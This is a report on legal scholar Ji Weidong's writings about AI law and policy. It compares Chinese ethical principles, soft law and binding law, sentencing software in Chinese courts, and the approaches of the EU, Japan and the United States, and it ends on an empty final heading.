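# Ji Weidong on the principles, law and policy of AI development

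## Ji Weidong's 2019 articles and the debate they entered

Ji Weidong (季卫东), born in Nanchang in 1957, is a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works on the sociology of law, comparative law and legal procedure. From 2018 he wrote a series of articles on artificial intelligence. One of them, published in 2019, discussed the ideas, laws and policies that should guide AI development. By then China had a national plan to lead the world in AI and several new sets of principles for it, but no general law on AI. Chinese lawyers disagreed about how much law the technology needed.

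### Career and writings on AI

Ji took his first law degree at Peking University in 1983 and then moved to Japan, where he earned a doctorate at Kyoto University in 1993, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *季卫东* (2021). He was on Kobe University's law faculty from 1990 to 2008, when he became dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law school. Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东* lists several books he published in Japanese, one of which won the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law's first prize for an outstanding work. His years in Japan explain why his footnotes on AI so often cite Japanese scholars, among them Hajime Yoshino, who began building computer systems for legal reasoning in the 1980s. Ji now directs his university's Center for AI Governance and Law and advises the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI, so he writes as a participant in the policy process.

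Ji wrote about procedure long before he wrote about AI. In a 1993 paper, he remarked that China's imperial codes had left almost no room for discretion in sentencing, and that their drafters might have designed software for automatic sentencing if computers had existed. Ji (2021) returned to this remark in *The Change of Judicial Power in China* because courts in Shandong had since introduced such software.

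That English article shares its title with the first article in Ji's series, 《人工智能时代的司法权之变》 (*Oriental Law*, 东方法学, 2018, no. 1), in which he asks how much of a judge's work a machine may take over. Three articles followed in 2019. In one (*Exploration and Free Views*, 探索与争鸣, no. 9), Ji considers how 5G mobile networks will affect society and the rule of law. 《人工智能开发的理念、法律以及政策》 ("Ideas, laws and policies for the development of AI", *Oriental Law*, no. 5, starting on p. 4) is about what should guide the people who build and govern AI. The last, 《人工智能时代的法律议论》 ("Legal argumentation in the AI era", *Chinese Journal of Law*, 法学研究, no. 6), is about whether computers can take part in legal reasoning without removing debate from it. In 2020 Ji edited a book on legal change in the AI era and wrote the editorial for a journal issue on AI and law in Asia.

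From here on, the views this report attributes to Ji come from texts related to the 2019 *Oriental Law* article, mainly the article on legal argumentation, the 2020 editorial and a June 2026 essay.

### How Ji reasons about values and risk

Legal argumentation (法律议论) is Ji's term for the reasoned exchange by which lawyers and judges reach and justify a decision. He contrasts it with legal interpretation in the strict, nineteenth-century sense, in which a judge deduces the result from the written rule and the facts, and the result is legitimate because the rule is. But once chance or personal judgement enters, the same rule and facts can yield several answers, and legitimacy needs another source. In legal argumentation, that source is a fair procedure in which the parties try to persuade each other until nobody has an objection left.

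Ji borrows a description of this exchange from the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue. People argue only about disputed claims, and only with those who disagree. Whoever disagrees must give reasons, and either side may appeal to beliefs that both hold. According to Ji, a computer can apply rules and find similar cases, but it cannot decide which of two valid rules takes priority or make a value judgement, so he wants it to remain an assistant in court.

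A short passage of the same article discusses risk regulation in general, but it is the closest Ji's 2019 work comes to a method for deciding how cautious AI policy should be. He takes the method from Stephen Breyer, then a justice of the US Supreme Court. Before people argue about a risky decision, they should estimate the probability of harm on a common scale, such as the number of cigarettes that would be equally harmful, and set priorities by the severity of the damage. They should compare the costs and benefits of regulating each risk. They also need to know which laws and agencies already cover the matter, and how those agencies assess and manage risk in practice.

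Ji wants this groundwork because public debate can reverse the ranking. People fear dramatic but unlikely events and take little notice of duller, more likely ones. He proposes more discussion among specialists, at a greater distance from politics, but says that values people have thought through should keep their priority.

The method works best for dangers with a long record, such as smoking or road traffic. Nobody has comparable figures for a new AI system, and the passage offers no substitute for them. It also leaves open who decides when the specialists' numbers conflict with a society's considered values. Advocates of quick innovation and advocates of strict control could both accept Ji's procedure and still reach opposite results.

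Ji's own leaning shows more clearly in his 2020 *Editorial* for the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which begins with the advantages he thinks Asia has in AI. China's large population and its wide use of e-commerce, online finance and mobile phones produce enormous amounts of data, which AI systems need. He adds that East Asian cultures are mostly pantheistic and friendly towards robots, and contrasts the Japanese cartoon *Astro Boy* with the *Terminator* films. His argument about data is stronger than his argument about culture, for which two works of fiction are thin support.

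The editorial then turns to harm, citing a 2019 dispute over the user agreement of ZAO, a face-swapping video app, and China's first court case about face recognition, from October of that year. Ji writes that both revealed "the tension between the modern rule-of-law system and AI technology". He still ends by hoping that scholars will help spread big data and AI further in the governance of society. This suggests that Ji supports the technology but wants legal safeguards around it, and that his disputes with others are mostly about which safeguards to adopt and how strict they should be.

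### The Chinese setting

Much of the Chinese writing on AI and law goes back to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which the State Council, China's cabinet, sent to its ministries and all provincial governments on 8 July 2017. According to Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, the plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, about 150 billion dollars. *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* (Shen and Liu, 2022) notes that it also called for a first set of ethical norms and legislation by 2020. Lucero (2019), however, in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, warned foreign readers against taking the Chinese government at its word, since even ambitious plans do not always match reality.

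Legal scholars responded at once. Mao Gaojie (毛高杰, 2018) reports in *人工智能法律问题探析* that the 2017 annual conference on jurisprudence, on the theme of law in the information age, drew more than two hundred participants, and that a number of universities founded research centres. Mao found that people's opinions varied with their professional position. New legal-service companies expected AI to replace part of what lawyers do, while officials and court staff hoped it would relieve overloaded judges and make judgments more uniform. Other researchers tried to analyse the possible effects without reaching a single conclusion. Few people knew both fields, so the lawyers wrote mostly about values and what ought to be. Ji tried to address this gap by having a doctoral student, Yi Junlin, review his article on legal argumentation from a computer science perspective before publication.

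In criminal law, the number of publications on AI rose sharply from 2017. Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) thought the plan had perhaps prompted the increase. Her article, *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, attacked the quality of the new scholarship and appeared in the same issue of *Oriental Law* as Ji's article on ideas, laws and policies.

That issue came out in a year when official and semi-official bodies published many AI principles. On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University, Tsinghua University and other institutions published fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of AI, including controlling risks, informed consent and long-term planning. In June a national expert committee published eight more. On 30 August a law forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai released guidelines, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,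 translated as *AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines*. In that translation, their topics for 2019 were the security of algorithms and data, intellectual property, social and employment issues, and legal liability.

### Ethical principles, soft law and binding law

These documents differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. For example, a zoo might scan the faces of its season-ticket holders at the gate. An ethical principle that AI should respect privacy carries no penalty and doesn't specify whether the scanner complies. Soft law is more specific. An industry standard might require the zoo to delete the images after thirty days and keep a second entrance for visitors who prefer a card. No court enforces the standard directly, but the zoo may follow it because a certificate depends on it, its trade association insists, or newspapers would notice a violation. Binding law gives somebody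 the power to compel compliance. If a statute requires visitors' consent, an agency can fine the zoo for scanning without it, and the visitors can sue.

These categories are less distinct in practice. A judge deciding whether the zoo took reasonable care may look at the industry standard as evidence of what careful operators do, so soft law can acquire legal effect without an act of parliament. Governments also use soft law deliberately. Japan's draft guidelines for AI research and development are an example of what Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, calls "state-induced self-regulation", in which a ministry organises the drafting and developers are meant to apply the result to themselves. The fifteen Beijing principles belong with the ethical statements, while the Shanghai guidelines come closer to soft law. Shen and Liu describe China's later course as a move from soft law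 to hard law, their term for binding law.

### Where Ji and others part

The widest disagreement is over how much risk a country should accept for the sake of innovation. In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), Ji (2026) describes two opposing camps. One wants strict rules for AI research. The other, the accelerationists, wants to speed up technological change, and Ji grants that they do not overlook the dangers. He calls on people to judge AI research by where humanity is heading this century, with changing social norms and new forms of state and law in mind, instead of treating it as a matter of technology, facilities and industry.

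By then, opinion among Chinese scholars had shifted towards legislation. In the introduction to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium on a possible AI statute, the editors called faster legislation the mainstream academic view, although its aims and specific rules remained in dispute. Others oppose rushing to legislate. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the same journal issue as Ji's, attributes the call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation to "risk anxiety" and objects that this approach treats AI as uniform, regardless of what a system can do or where people use it.

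A related dispute concerns foreign models. In his editorial, Ji puts the European Commission's expert guidelines of April 2019 beside the Chinese principles and Japan's five basic concepts, which include a balance of benefits and risks and an emphasis on soft law. He concludes that the international community has reached some basic consensus, though this conclusion may be partly Stefan Larsson's, since it closes a paragraph introducing a paper by the Swedish scholar. Consensus at this level is also easy to reach. Europe was already combining soft with binding law while Japan preferred soft law, so a Chinese legislator who agreed with every shared principle would still have had to choose between the two approaches.

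Another question was who should pay when an AI system does harm. The Shanghai guidelines included legal liability in their list for 2019, but the Japanese draft, as Kozuka points out, left it aside. Ji approached the problem through the courts, where he feared that judges, programmers and technology companies who share in a decision would blame one another. Some of his contemporaries considered making the AI system itself a legal person that could owe damages. Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, thought this feasible, with a compulsory insurance fund in place of a company's registered capital. Shi did not think it urgent, however, as long as existing law could resolve the cases that arose.

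## Should AI be guided by ethical principles or binding rules?

Ji's answer depends on what people let an AI system decide. He welcomes software that searches and sorts if its designers take care. When software shares in decisions that the state enforces, he wants a statute to define who holds the power to decide. He does not state this as a general test; it is inferred from his two articles on AI in courts, the use he worked out most fully.

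### Innovation, risk and Ji's principles

Ji traces both the benefits and the dangers of AI to deep learning's ability to find patterns that nobody specified. Deep learning trains layered networks on large amounts of data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that people wrote. In his article on legal argumentation, Ji welcomes this ability because it uncovers new problems and widens the range of choices. But it also makes the results harder to predict, verify and control. Connecting many such systems makes this harder still, because they react to one another and can change in ways that no single developer planned. If Ji is right, no rule can remove all the unpredictability without giving up much of the benefit, so policymakers have to decide where they can tolerate unpredictable results.

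Ji applies principles that predate AI, taking eight conditions of good law from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller held that rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, that they should not apply to past conduct, and that the government should follow them too. Ji sees one aim behind all eight, which is to stop those who make and apply the law from acting arbitrarily. In his work on courts, he asks whether a legal system that uses machines still meets these standards, rather than writing a separate ethics for machines.

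Ji expects AI to disturb the law more than Liu Yanhong does, because he thinks it can change who exercises judicial power. Liu argued in 2019 that AI leaves basic legal doctrine intact and that lawyers only have to apply familiar knowledge to new settings. Simon Chesterman takes a position between them in *从伦理到法律* ("From ethics to law", 2025). He thinks people often exaggerate the need for new rules, but that some are necessary to secure human control and transparency, including limits on the decisions that officials may hand over to AI.

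### The eight principles of June 2019

The national expert committee issued its principles on 17 June 2019 for everyone involved in AI, from researchers to users. DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), gives the headings as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

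Several of these principles match Ji's concerns. The committee wants developers to eliminate bias from data, algorithms and products, to make systems more transparent and explainable, and to clarify who is responsible for what. It also covers matters that his articles on courts do not, such as regional inequality, data monopolies and the environment. But its wording is often soft. For example, systems should "gradually achieve" auditability, so a company can release a product that nobody can yet audit and still claim to follow the principle.

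The largest difference is over the right to contest a result and have a person reconsider it. Ji holds that decisions get their legitimacy from this kind of exchange, but the committee doesn't mention such a right. It gives people a right to know about AI and its possible risks and, where their personal information is involved, a right to choose. A court could therefore satisfy the committee by using a sentencing program that is unbiased, secure and explainable, even if the accused had nobody to argue with.

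The committee's eighth principle, agile governance, addresses the conflict between innovation and risk. In general, agile governance means that regulators start with light rules, watch what happens and revise often, because a detailed statute may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The committee asks people to respect the "natural laws" of AI development, to look for risks and resolve them while promoting innovation, and to keep improving management over the whole life of a product. It also calls for continued research on the risks of more advanced systems.

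The committee does not say who should revise the rules, what evidence should prompt a revision, or how long a known danger may continue before they are revised. It wants AI development to be "innovative and orderly" but does not say which matters more.

Some later proposals are more specific. Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that trust should be the central purpose of a Chinese AI law. The statute would contain a few lasting prohibitions, such as one on algorithmic discrimination, and regulators would update the technical standards under it. They would also adjust how closely they supervise a company according to how much people trust it, as measured by surveys, complaints and outside assessments. The division between lasting and adjustable rules is useful. Using trust as a measure is riskier, since people may trust a persuasive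 system that is often wrong.

Fuller's conditions suggest where to make that division. Frequent revision does little harm to a standard for testing software, but it would seriously harm an accused person's right to challenge the software's output, because people can rely on that right only if it stays the same from one case to the next.

### What AI does to a trial

Courts in Shandong province began using sentencing software in 2006, starting with the Zichuan District Court. The court's president, Wang Jiandong, explained that judges in rural, mountainous areas often lacked professional training and abused their discretion. Ji takes this argument seriously. Corruption, wrongful judgments and contradictory rulings had damaged public confidence, and a program recommends the same sentence whenever it receives the same facts. He accepts that such tools can make rulings in similar cases more consistent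 and easier to predict.

Ji's first worry is that the hearing will lose its purpose. A program can weigh only the facts its designers provided for, so it may leave out local circumstances or a complicated history between the parties. The judge can change the program's draft judgment, but Ji expects that judges will sooner or later rely heavily on it. Chinese courts' caseloads were growing by more than ten per cent a year, the law sets deadlines for trials, and people tend to take the easier path. Lawyers would still speak at the hearing, but what they said would rarely affect the result.

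Ji describes the outcome as a paradox of "algorithmic dictatorship". Courts adopt software to get rid of judges' personal whims, but nobody in the courtroom can examine how the software reaches its decisions, which may look just as arbitrary to the defendant.

His second worry is discrimination. Ji points out that statistics can correct an error in a single case while preserving one that runs through the whole system. If a city's courts had for years given migrant workers longer sentences for theft, a tool trained on those judgments would treat the one judge who gave migrants equal sentences as an outlier. Similar cases would then get consistent but unjust sentences. Ji adds that Chinese legal data were of poor quality, and that some were falsified to improve performance figures.

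Courts were not necessarily close to this outcome. In *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, found that legal AI in China drew much attention in official policy and scholarship but little enthusiasm in judicial practice. He blamed weak preparation, insufficient data and technical limits, among other things. Ji's own examples are mostly local experiments, so his warning is about where the courts were heading.

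### Why Ji keeps AI an aid

Some of Ji's reasons concern what computers can do. In 2019 he wrote that they lacked common sense, which people would have to supply through an enormous database, and that they handled symbols without understanding their meaning. The first point is much weaker now, because language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text and can discuss cases that no programmer foresaw.

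His argument from legitimacy has held up better because it does not depend on the state of the technology. Judges make the final decision, and the law protects them from outside interference, because they pass a strict selection process, hear both sides in public and give reasons that a higher court can review. A program that drafts judgments has met none of these conditions, however accurate it is. If its draft in effect decides the case, part of the judge's power has passed to the company that processes the data, and the judge can blame the machine for a bad result.

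Ji does, however, want lawyers to help computers weigh values, and he sketches a method using a network of six legal arguments, here labelled A to F. Arguments that bear on each other are linked. C is linked to A, B, D and E, while D and E are also linked to each other and to F. Simply counting links puts C first with four, ahead of D and E with three each.

A second method, from the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, gives more credit for links to well-connected arguments. Each argument's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores, so D gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and C gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Repeating this until the proportions settle gives C, D and E equal scores, although Ji's table puts C slightly behind. The choice of formula therefore affects which argument ranks first, and neither formula measures which one deserves to win. Ji also suggests counting how often a principle appears in judgments,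 the mass media and online opinion. This is hard to reconcile with his view that public alarm should not displace values that people have thought through.

Perhaps for this reason, he proposes safeguards for the method. Legal experts should supervise the system's training. It should be designed to let the parties argue face to face, through an ordered series of moves in which each side can make a claim, concede or deny a point, cite a rule and rebut the other. Both sides should get a fair share of speaking time and the burden of proof.

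Ji turns to binding law to allocate power. When he wrote, China was revising its statutes on the organisation of courts and on judges, and he wanted the revised statutes to define who takes part in a decision. He complained that the drafts did not clearly set out the rights and duties of judicial assistants, and that data departments, computer engineers and outside contractors already had a large influence on trials.

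These safeguards may not stop the overworked judges Ji describes from signing whatever the software drafts, even if a statute calls it an aid. As a partial remedy, Wang Yi would require developers to explain the basis of a decision, the sources of the data and the factors that mattered in high-risk uses such as sentencing. The person affected could use that explanation to demand a review. This would give the accused something specific to dispute, and would turn Ji's "room for argument" into a right that a higher court could enforce.

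### Can norms without penalties work?

Ji's work offers less on how to secure compliance outside the courts. Shen Kui (2024), a law professor at Peking University, addresses this problem in *论软法的实施机制* ("On the mechanisms for implementing soft law"). He treats ethical norms for AI as soft law and finds that they have an "effectiveness deficit", meaning that people put a lot of work into writing them but compliance is low.

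Part of his evidence comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that had collected more than 160 sets of AI guidelines by 2020, only ten of which had any means of enforcement. He also cites an experiment by researchers at North Carolina State University, in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers answered eleven questions about ethical decisions. The researchers told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and did not show it to the other. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that handing people a code achieves little, but the researchers did not test a code backed by training, audits or the threat of losing a contract.

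Shen Kui gives seven causes for the deficit. Nobody can enforce the norms, their language is vague, and the many documents overlap and conflict. Companies have little reason to accept extra costs in a market that rewards speed. Compliance can depend on earlier violations, as when developers build privacy-protecting tools with data that others collected intrusively. Business and science have their own measures of success, which outside ethics hardly affects. He thinks the deepest cause is that governments and companies treat the advance of AI as inevitable. He borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft.

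Shen Kui still defends soft law. Organisations can adapt it to particular technologies, experiment with it, apply it across borders and revise it faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Widely shared norms also put pressure on those who ignore them. To make soft law work, he proposes changing the incentives to comply. Governments could buy only products that meet the norms, and regulators could supervise compliant companies more lightly. Employees can protest, as Google's did over a military project. Engineers can use tools such as a standard data sheet that records how a training dataset was assembled. Binding law can also help. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's failure to keep its public promises on AI ethics as a deceptive practice.

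Ji and Shen Kui both start from persuasion. Shen Kui holds that soft law binds through it, and Ji thinks the rule of law should win people over instead of compelling them. But persuasion works in a courtroom partly because procedure requires each side to respond, while a company that ignores an ethics code may never have to respond to anyone. Ji offers no equivalent to Shen Kui's incentives, which is a serious gap for commercial AI.

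For courts, Ji has the better argument. Shen Kui himself notes that public pressure works only when customers care about the norms and can take their business elsewhere, and a defendant can't choose a court with better software. Purchasing rules might still improve the software courts buy, but the people it harms have no market power, so they need statutory rights.

### Fitting rules to what a system can do

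Sun Xiaoxia, the Zhejiang University professor whose 2026 essay blamed "risk anxiety" for the demand for early and strict regulation, objects that legislators usually start by listing the dangers of AI and writing a rule for each. He would start with the system itself. He splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into its two characters. 能 is ability, or what a system can do and how fast. 智 is understanding, which includes reasoning, explanation, judgement and the correction of one's own mistakes. On his account, much of the danger arises when a system with great ability and little understanding takes on a task that needs both. An opaque model that does limited harm in a game could do serious harm in a hospital.

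He divides tasks into four types. In courts and education, human judgement should come before efficiency. In medicine, driving and military uses, a system's ability and its understanding should both meet fixed safety standards. Finance and public administration should put fairness and audits first. Media and industry can put efficiency first, as long as they respect copyright, authenticity and workers' rights. The rules should also change as systems mature. Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying uses by field and consequence without considering how mature the systems are, so it may restrict immature systems too much and highly autonomous ones too little.

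Sun also accuses those who fear AI of a mistake in probability. They imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. That is correct, but a legislator who prepares for each risk separately does not make this mistake. If ten independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that all ten occur is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 per cent.

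Measuring understanding is a harder problem for his proposal. Sun concedes that nobody can observe it directly, so the law has to rely on signs such as reasoning, explanation and the transfer of knowledge to new areas. A system can show these signs even when its convincing explanation has little to do with how it reached its answer. Systems also improve quickly, so regulators would have to reclassify them repeatedly and would face the questions that the expert committee left open under agile governance.

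Sun and Ji both conclude that people should stay in charge of courts, but their reasons differ, and the difference could matter later. If rules depend on how much a system understands, as Sun argues, there will be pressure to relax human control once machines reason as well as judges. Ji's argument from legitimacy would still apply then, because a defendant could still demand a decision from someone who has heard both sides and is answerable for the outcome. Outside the courts, Sun's approach is more useful, because a legislator can at least use his four types to treat a medical scanner differently from a video-editing program, while Ji's articles on courts contain no comparable scheme.

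## What Ji took from the EU, the US and Japan, and what they did next

In his articles on courts, Ji borrows more from foreign jurists such as Breyer and Fuller than from foreign governments. In the 2020 editorial, he compares official documents and finds a consensus among them, but does not pick a model for China to copy. The American policies he discusses date from 2025 and 2026, and he is much more critical of them.

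### Europe and the United States in 2019

The European guidelines in Ji's comparison are the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. Their four principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also set out seven requirements that are more practical, including human oversight and technical robustness. Companies can use a list of questions in the guidelines to check themselves, but could not be fined for failing the check.

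Some Chinese readers took the guidelines as a warning. A commentary on the news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2019) argued that China's internet had succeeded by developing first and governing later, but that AI could not follow that path because platforms with a billion users would apply it on a huge scale before anyone understood its effects on privacy, ethics and jobs. In his editorial, Ji counts the same abundance of users and data among Asia's advantages.

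The United States began with a different concern, which was maintaining its leadership in AI. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to prioritise AI research, open government data to researchers, train workers and reduce barriers to using AI, while protecting privacy and civil liberties. It imposed no duties on private developers. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) described the administration as moving tentatively towards a "light-touch" federal policy. California, by contrast, had already restricted police use of face recognition. This division between federal and state policy became the main dispute in American AI policy six years later.

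### Japan's draft guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2017) announced its draft AI research and development guidelines on 28 July 2017, in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society*. The guidelines begin with five "basic philosophies" that match the five concepts in Ji's editorial: a human-centred society, non-binding rules shared internationally, a balance of benefits and risks, no excessive burden on developers, and regular revision. Nine principles for developers follow. Kozuka sorts them by purpose. The first, collaboration, promotes the benefits of AI, the next six limit its risks, and the last two are meant to make it acceptable to users.

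| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Make systems able to work with one another, and watch for risks that arise from connecting them |
| Transparency | Make inputs and outputs verifiable and judgements explainable |
| Controllability | Test systems in advance, and consider human supervision and ways to shut them down |
| Safety | Prevent harm to life, body or property through the machinery that AI controls |
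| Security | Protect systems against intruders, physical attacks and accidents |
| Privacy | Assess risks to privacy in advance and design systems to avoid them |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and autonomy, and prevent discrimination learned from biased data |
| User assistance | Give users timely choices and controls that vulnerable people can use too |
| Accountability | Inform users about the system and involve the people it affects |

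Some of these principles are demanding. Under the transparency principle, for example, developers cannot excuse a system's harmful behaviour by saying it learned that behaviour after they finished coding it. They should make it possible to check afterwards how the system learned.

Kozuka distinguishes three kinds of self-regulation that the Japanese state initiates. A statute may delegate the details to an industry, companies may commit themselves to one reading of an existing statute, or the state may organise rules where no statute exists yet. The AI draft is an example of the third kind, which officials choose when they fear that an early law would stifle a technology but still want the public to trust it. Industry also wanted light regulation. While the ministry was drafting, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, told it that innovation in AI required a "free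 and open environment".

The choice of drafters also affected the guidelines. The ministry's first study group, in 2015, had twelve members, none of them lawyers. Its successor had forty-seven, including a few lawyers. The body that wrote the guidelines met under the ministry's research institute rather than as a formal council. Kozuka thinks this gave it the freedom to start from a picture of a good society. It also took up medicine and self-driving cars, although other ministries were setting up their own groups on those subjects.

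The drafters wrote repeatedly of risk but avoided the question of legal liability. Suppose a company sells a delivery robot without testing it and the robot injures a pedestrian. The controllability and safety principles imply that the company should have tested the robot, but they do not settle whether it must pay compensation, and no agency is assigned to check. Kozuka thinks the drafters left liability out deliberately because they did not want to influence how courts would decide such cases.

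He sees a danger in the emphasis on explanation. If the developer has explained how a system works, the user may seem to have accepted the risk of whatever it does. Kozuka objects that accountability can also mean answering for the results. He suggests that the guidelines may have worked as a "safe harbour", because a developer who followed them could at least show that it had no bad motive. That would benefit developers without giving the pedestrian a matching right.

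The draft is addressed to the people who build AI, so it offers little help with the problem Ji cares about most, which is what power a judge or official may hand over to AI. It also does not support his suggestion that East Asian friendliness towards robots is an advantage. Kozuka looked for such a cultural element in the draft and found none, perhaps because it would have been useless in a text meant for other countries.

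That international purpose was unusual for Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then the responsible minister, presented the proposal to her G7 counterparts in April 2016, and the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines* describes the finished text as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan (2026), in *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究*, place Japan in the second tier of AI technology but credit it with helping to align the AI principles of the OECD, the G7 and the G20. If they are right, Japanese diplomats, who had chosen a non-binding form of agreement, helped produce the consensus that Ji noticed in 2020.

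### Europe turns to binding law

The EU went furthest beyond that consensus. The Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It is the best-known example of risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, for example in hiring or credit scoring, if companies manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. For chatbots, companies mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no new duties for most other software. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

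For courts, the Act comes close to what Ji wanted. It classifies software as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. According to its preamble, such tools may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. People significantly affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of its role in the decision. The right to a new hearing, which matters more in Ji's theory, still depends on other laws.

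The Act took effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Even a detailed statute thus depended on standards, a form of soft law, that took longer to write.

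Wang Yi reports a different complaint from Chinese critics, that Europe's strict tiers make it harder for small and medium-sized companies to innovate. The Act softens this with lower maximum fines for small companies and priority access to supervised test environments. But a small company still has to work out which tier its product belongs in and document the answer, with fewer lawyers than a large one.

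### Japan passes a law without penalties

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law, which promotes the development and use of AI. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister, which should reduce the rivalry between ministries that Kozuka described. It also requires the government to adopt a national plan, and companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights or interests, the government can investigate and then advise or guide the companies involved. It cannot fine them under this law for ignoring the advice, although privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply.

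The law also requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. In December 2025 JANE submitted comments on the draft, much as it had on the earlier guidelines in 2017. The method had changed little, except that it now had a basis in statute.

Japan has stayed closest to the balance that Ji cited in 2020. Its law is easy to revise and places little burden on developers. It would not meet his demands for the courts, because it gives people no right to contest a decision that a machine has influenced.

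### Ji on accelerationism and American policy

Ji's June 2026 essay began as a talk at a University of Hong Kong forum in October 2025. He starts with two views of intelligence. Humanists such as Descartes hold that consciousness or intuition sets people apart and that no programmer can reproduce it. Others, from Leibniz to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, think machines could do everything people do. Ji places the dispute between strict regulators and accelerationists within this second group.

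This division is too simple. People can also want strict rules because they think machines lack human understanding, and Ji gave that reason in 2019 for keeping computers in an assisting role. Nearly all of the essay is about accelerationism. He says little about strict regulation, explaining that the literature on it is already large, and never mentions the EU's AI Act.

Ji takes his definition of accelerationism from the British scholar Benjamin Noys, who describes it as the view that if capitalism produces forces that can dissolve it, radicals should push capitalism further. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land expected technology and capitalism to drive each other on until existing institutions collapsed. His successors split, and left-wing accelerationists argued in a 2013 manifesto that capitalism holds technology back and wanted to use technology for social change. Land moved towards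 the ideas of the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who proposed running the state like a company. A chief executive would govern it, guided by markets and algorithms instead of public opinion, and people who disliked the result could leave.

Ji calls this a paradox because it combines extreme individual freedom with corporate dictatorship. It also conflicts with his own theory of law, though he does not make the connection. Legal argumentation requires that a person who objects to a decision get an answer, while Yarvin's state only lets that person leave.

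A newer branch, effective accelerationism, appeared after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Its supporters want to unconditionally advance artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Ji sees its influence, "more or less", in three American documents: a bill the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and its legislative framework of March 2026.

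A clause in the House bill would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Ji mentions the House vote but not the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove the clause. The bill became law without it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The framework of March 2026 followed from that order. Ji's examples therefore show what the White House wanted more than what Congress was willing to enact.

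The Action Plan also fits Ji's description only in part. It aims to remove regulation and build data centres quickly, but it also calls for research into how AI systems work and for tests of whether they endanger national security. Its stated purpose is to win a race against other countries, which a government could want without being influenced by Land or Yarvin. Ji shows that Yarvin has admirers around Trump, including Vice President J. D. Vance, but not that they shaped the AI documents. He also repeats the common view that Elon Musk supports effective accelerationism, although Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

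American policy has changed direction before. In autumn 2023, under President Biden, the United States withdrew proposals from two sets of trade talks to keep room for regulating AI at home, as Kawashima (川島, 2025) recounts in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*. Ji records a later sign of caution in a note. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding flaws in software, and American agencies began to intervene out of concern for banks, hospitals and other essential services. Their intervention does not fit easily with Ji's picture of accelerationists at the centre of power.

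Ji describes accelerationism at length without endorsing it. He calls Land and Yarvin's programme extreme and writes of technological "tyrants" in Washington. The journal's editors summarise his message as a warning about the uncertainty this trend creates. But he does not endorse strict regulation either. He calls for judging AI research by its wider effects on society, which does not settle whether a legislator should follow the EU's approach or Japan's.

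Ji asks in his title whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0". The original consensus was a set of free-market policies that institutions in Washington urged on developing countries, often as a condition of loans. Ji does not identify a comparable way for the United States to spread accelerationism abroad, so he is right to pose the comparison as a question.

### China's unfinished AI law

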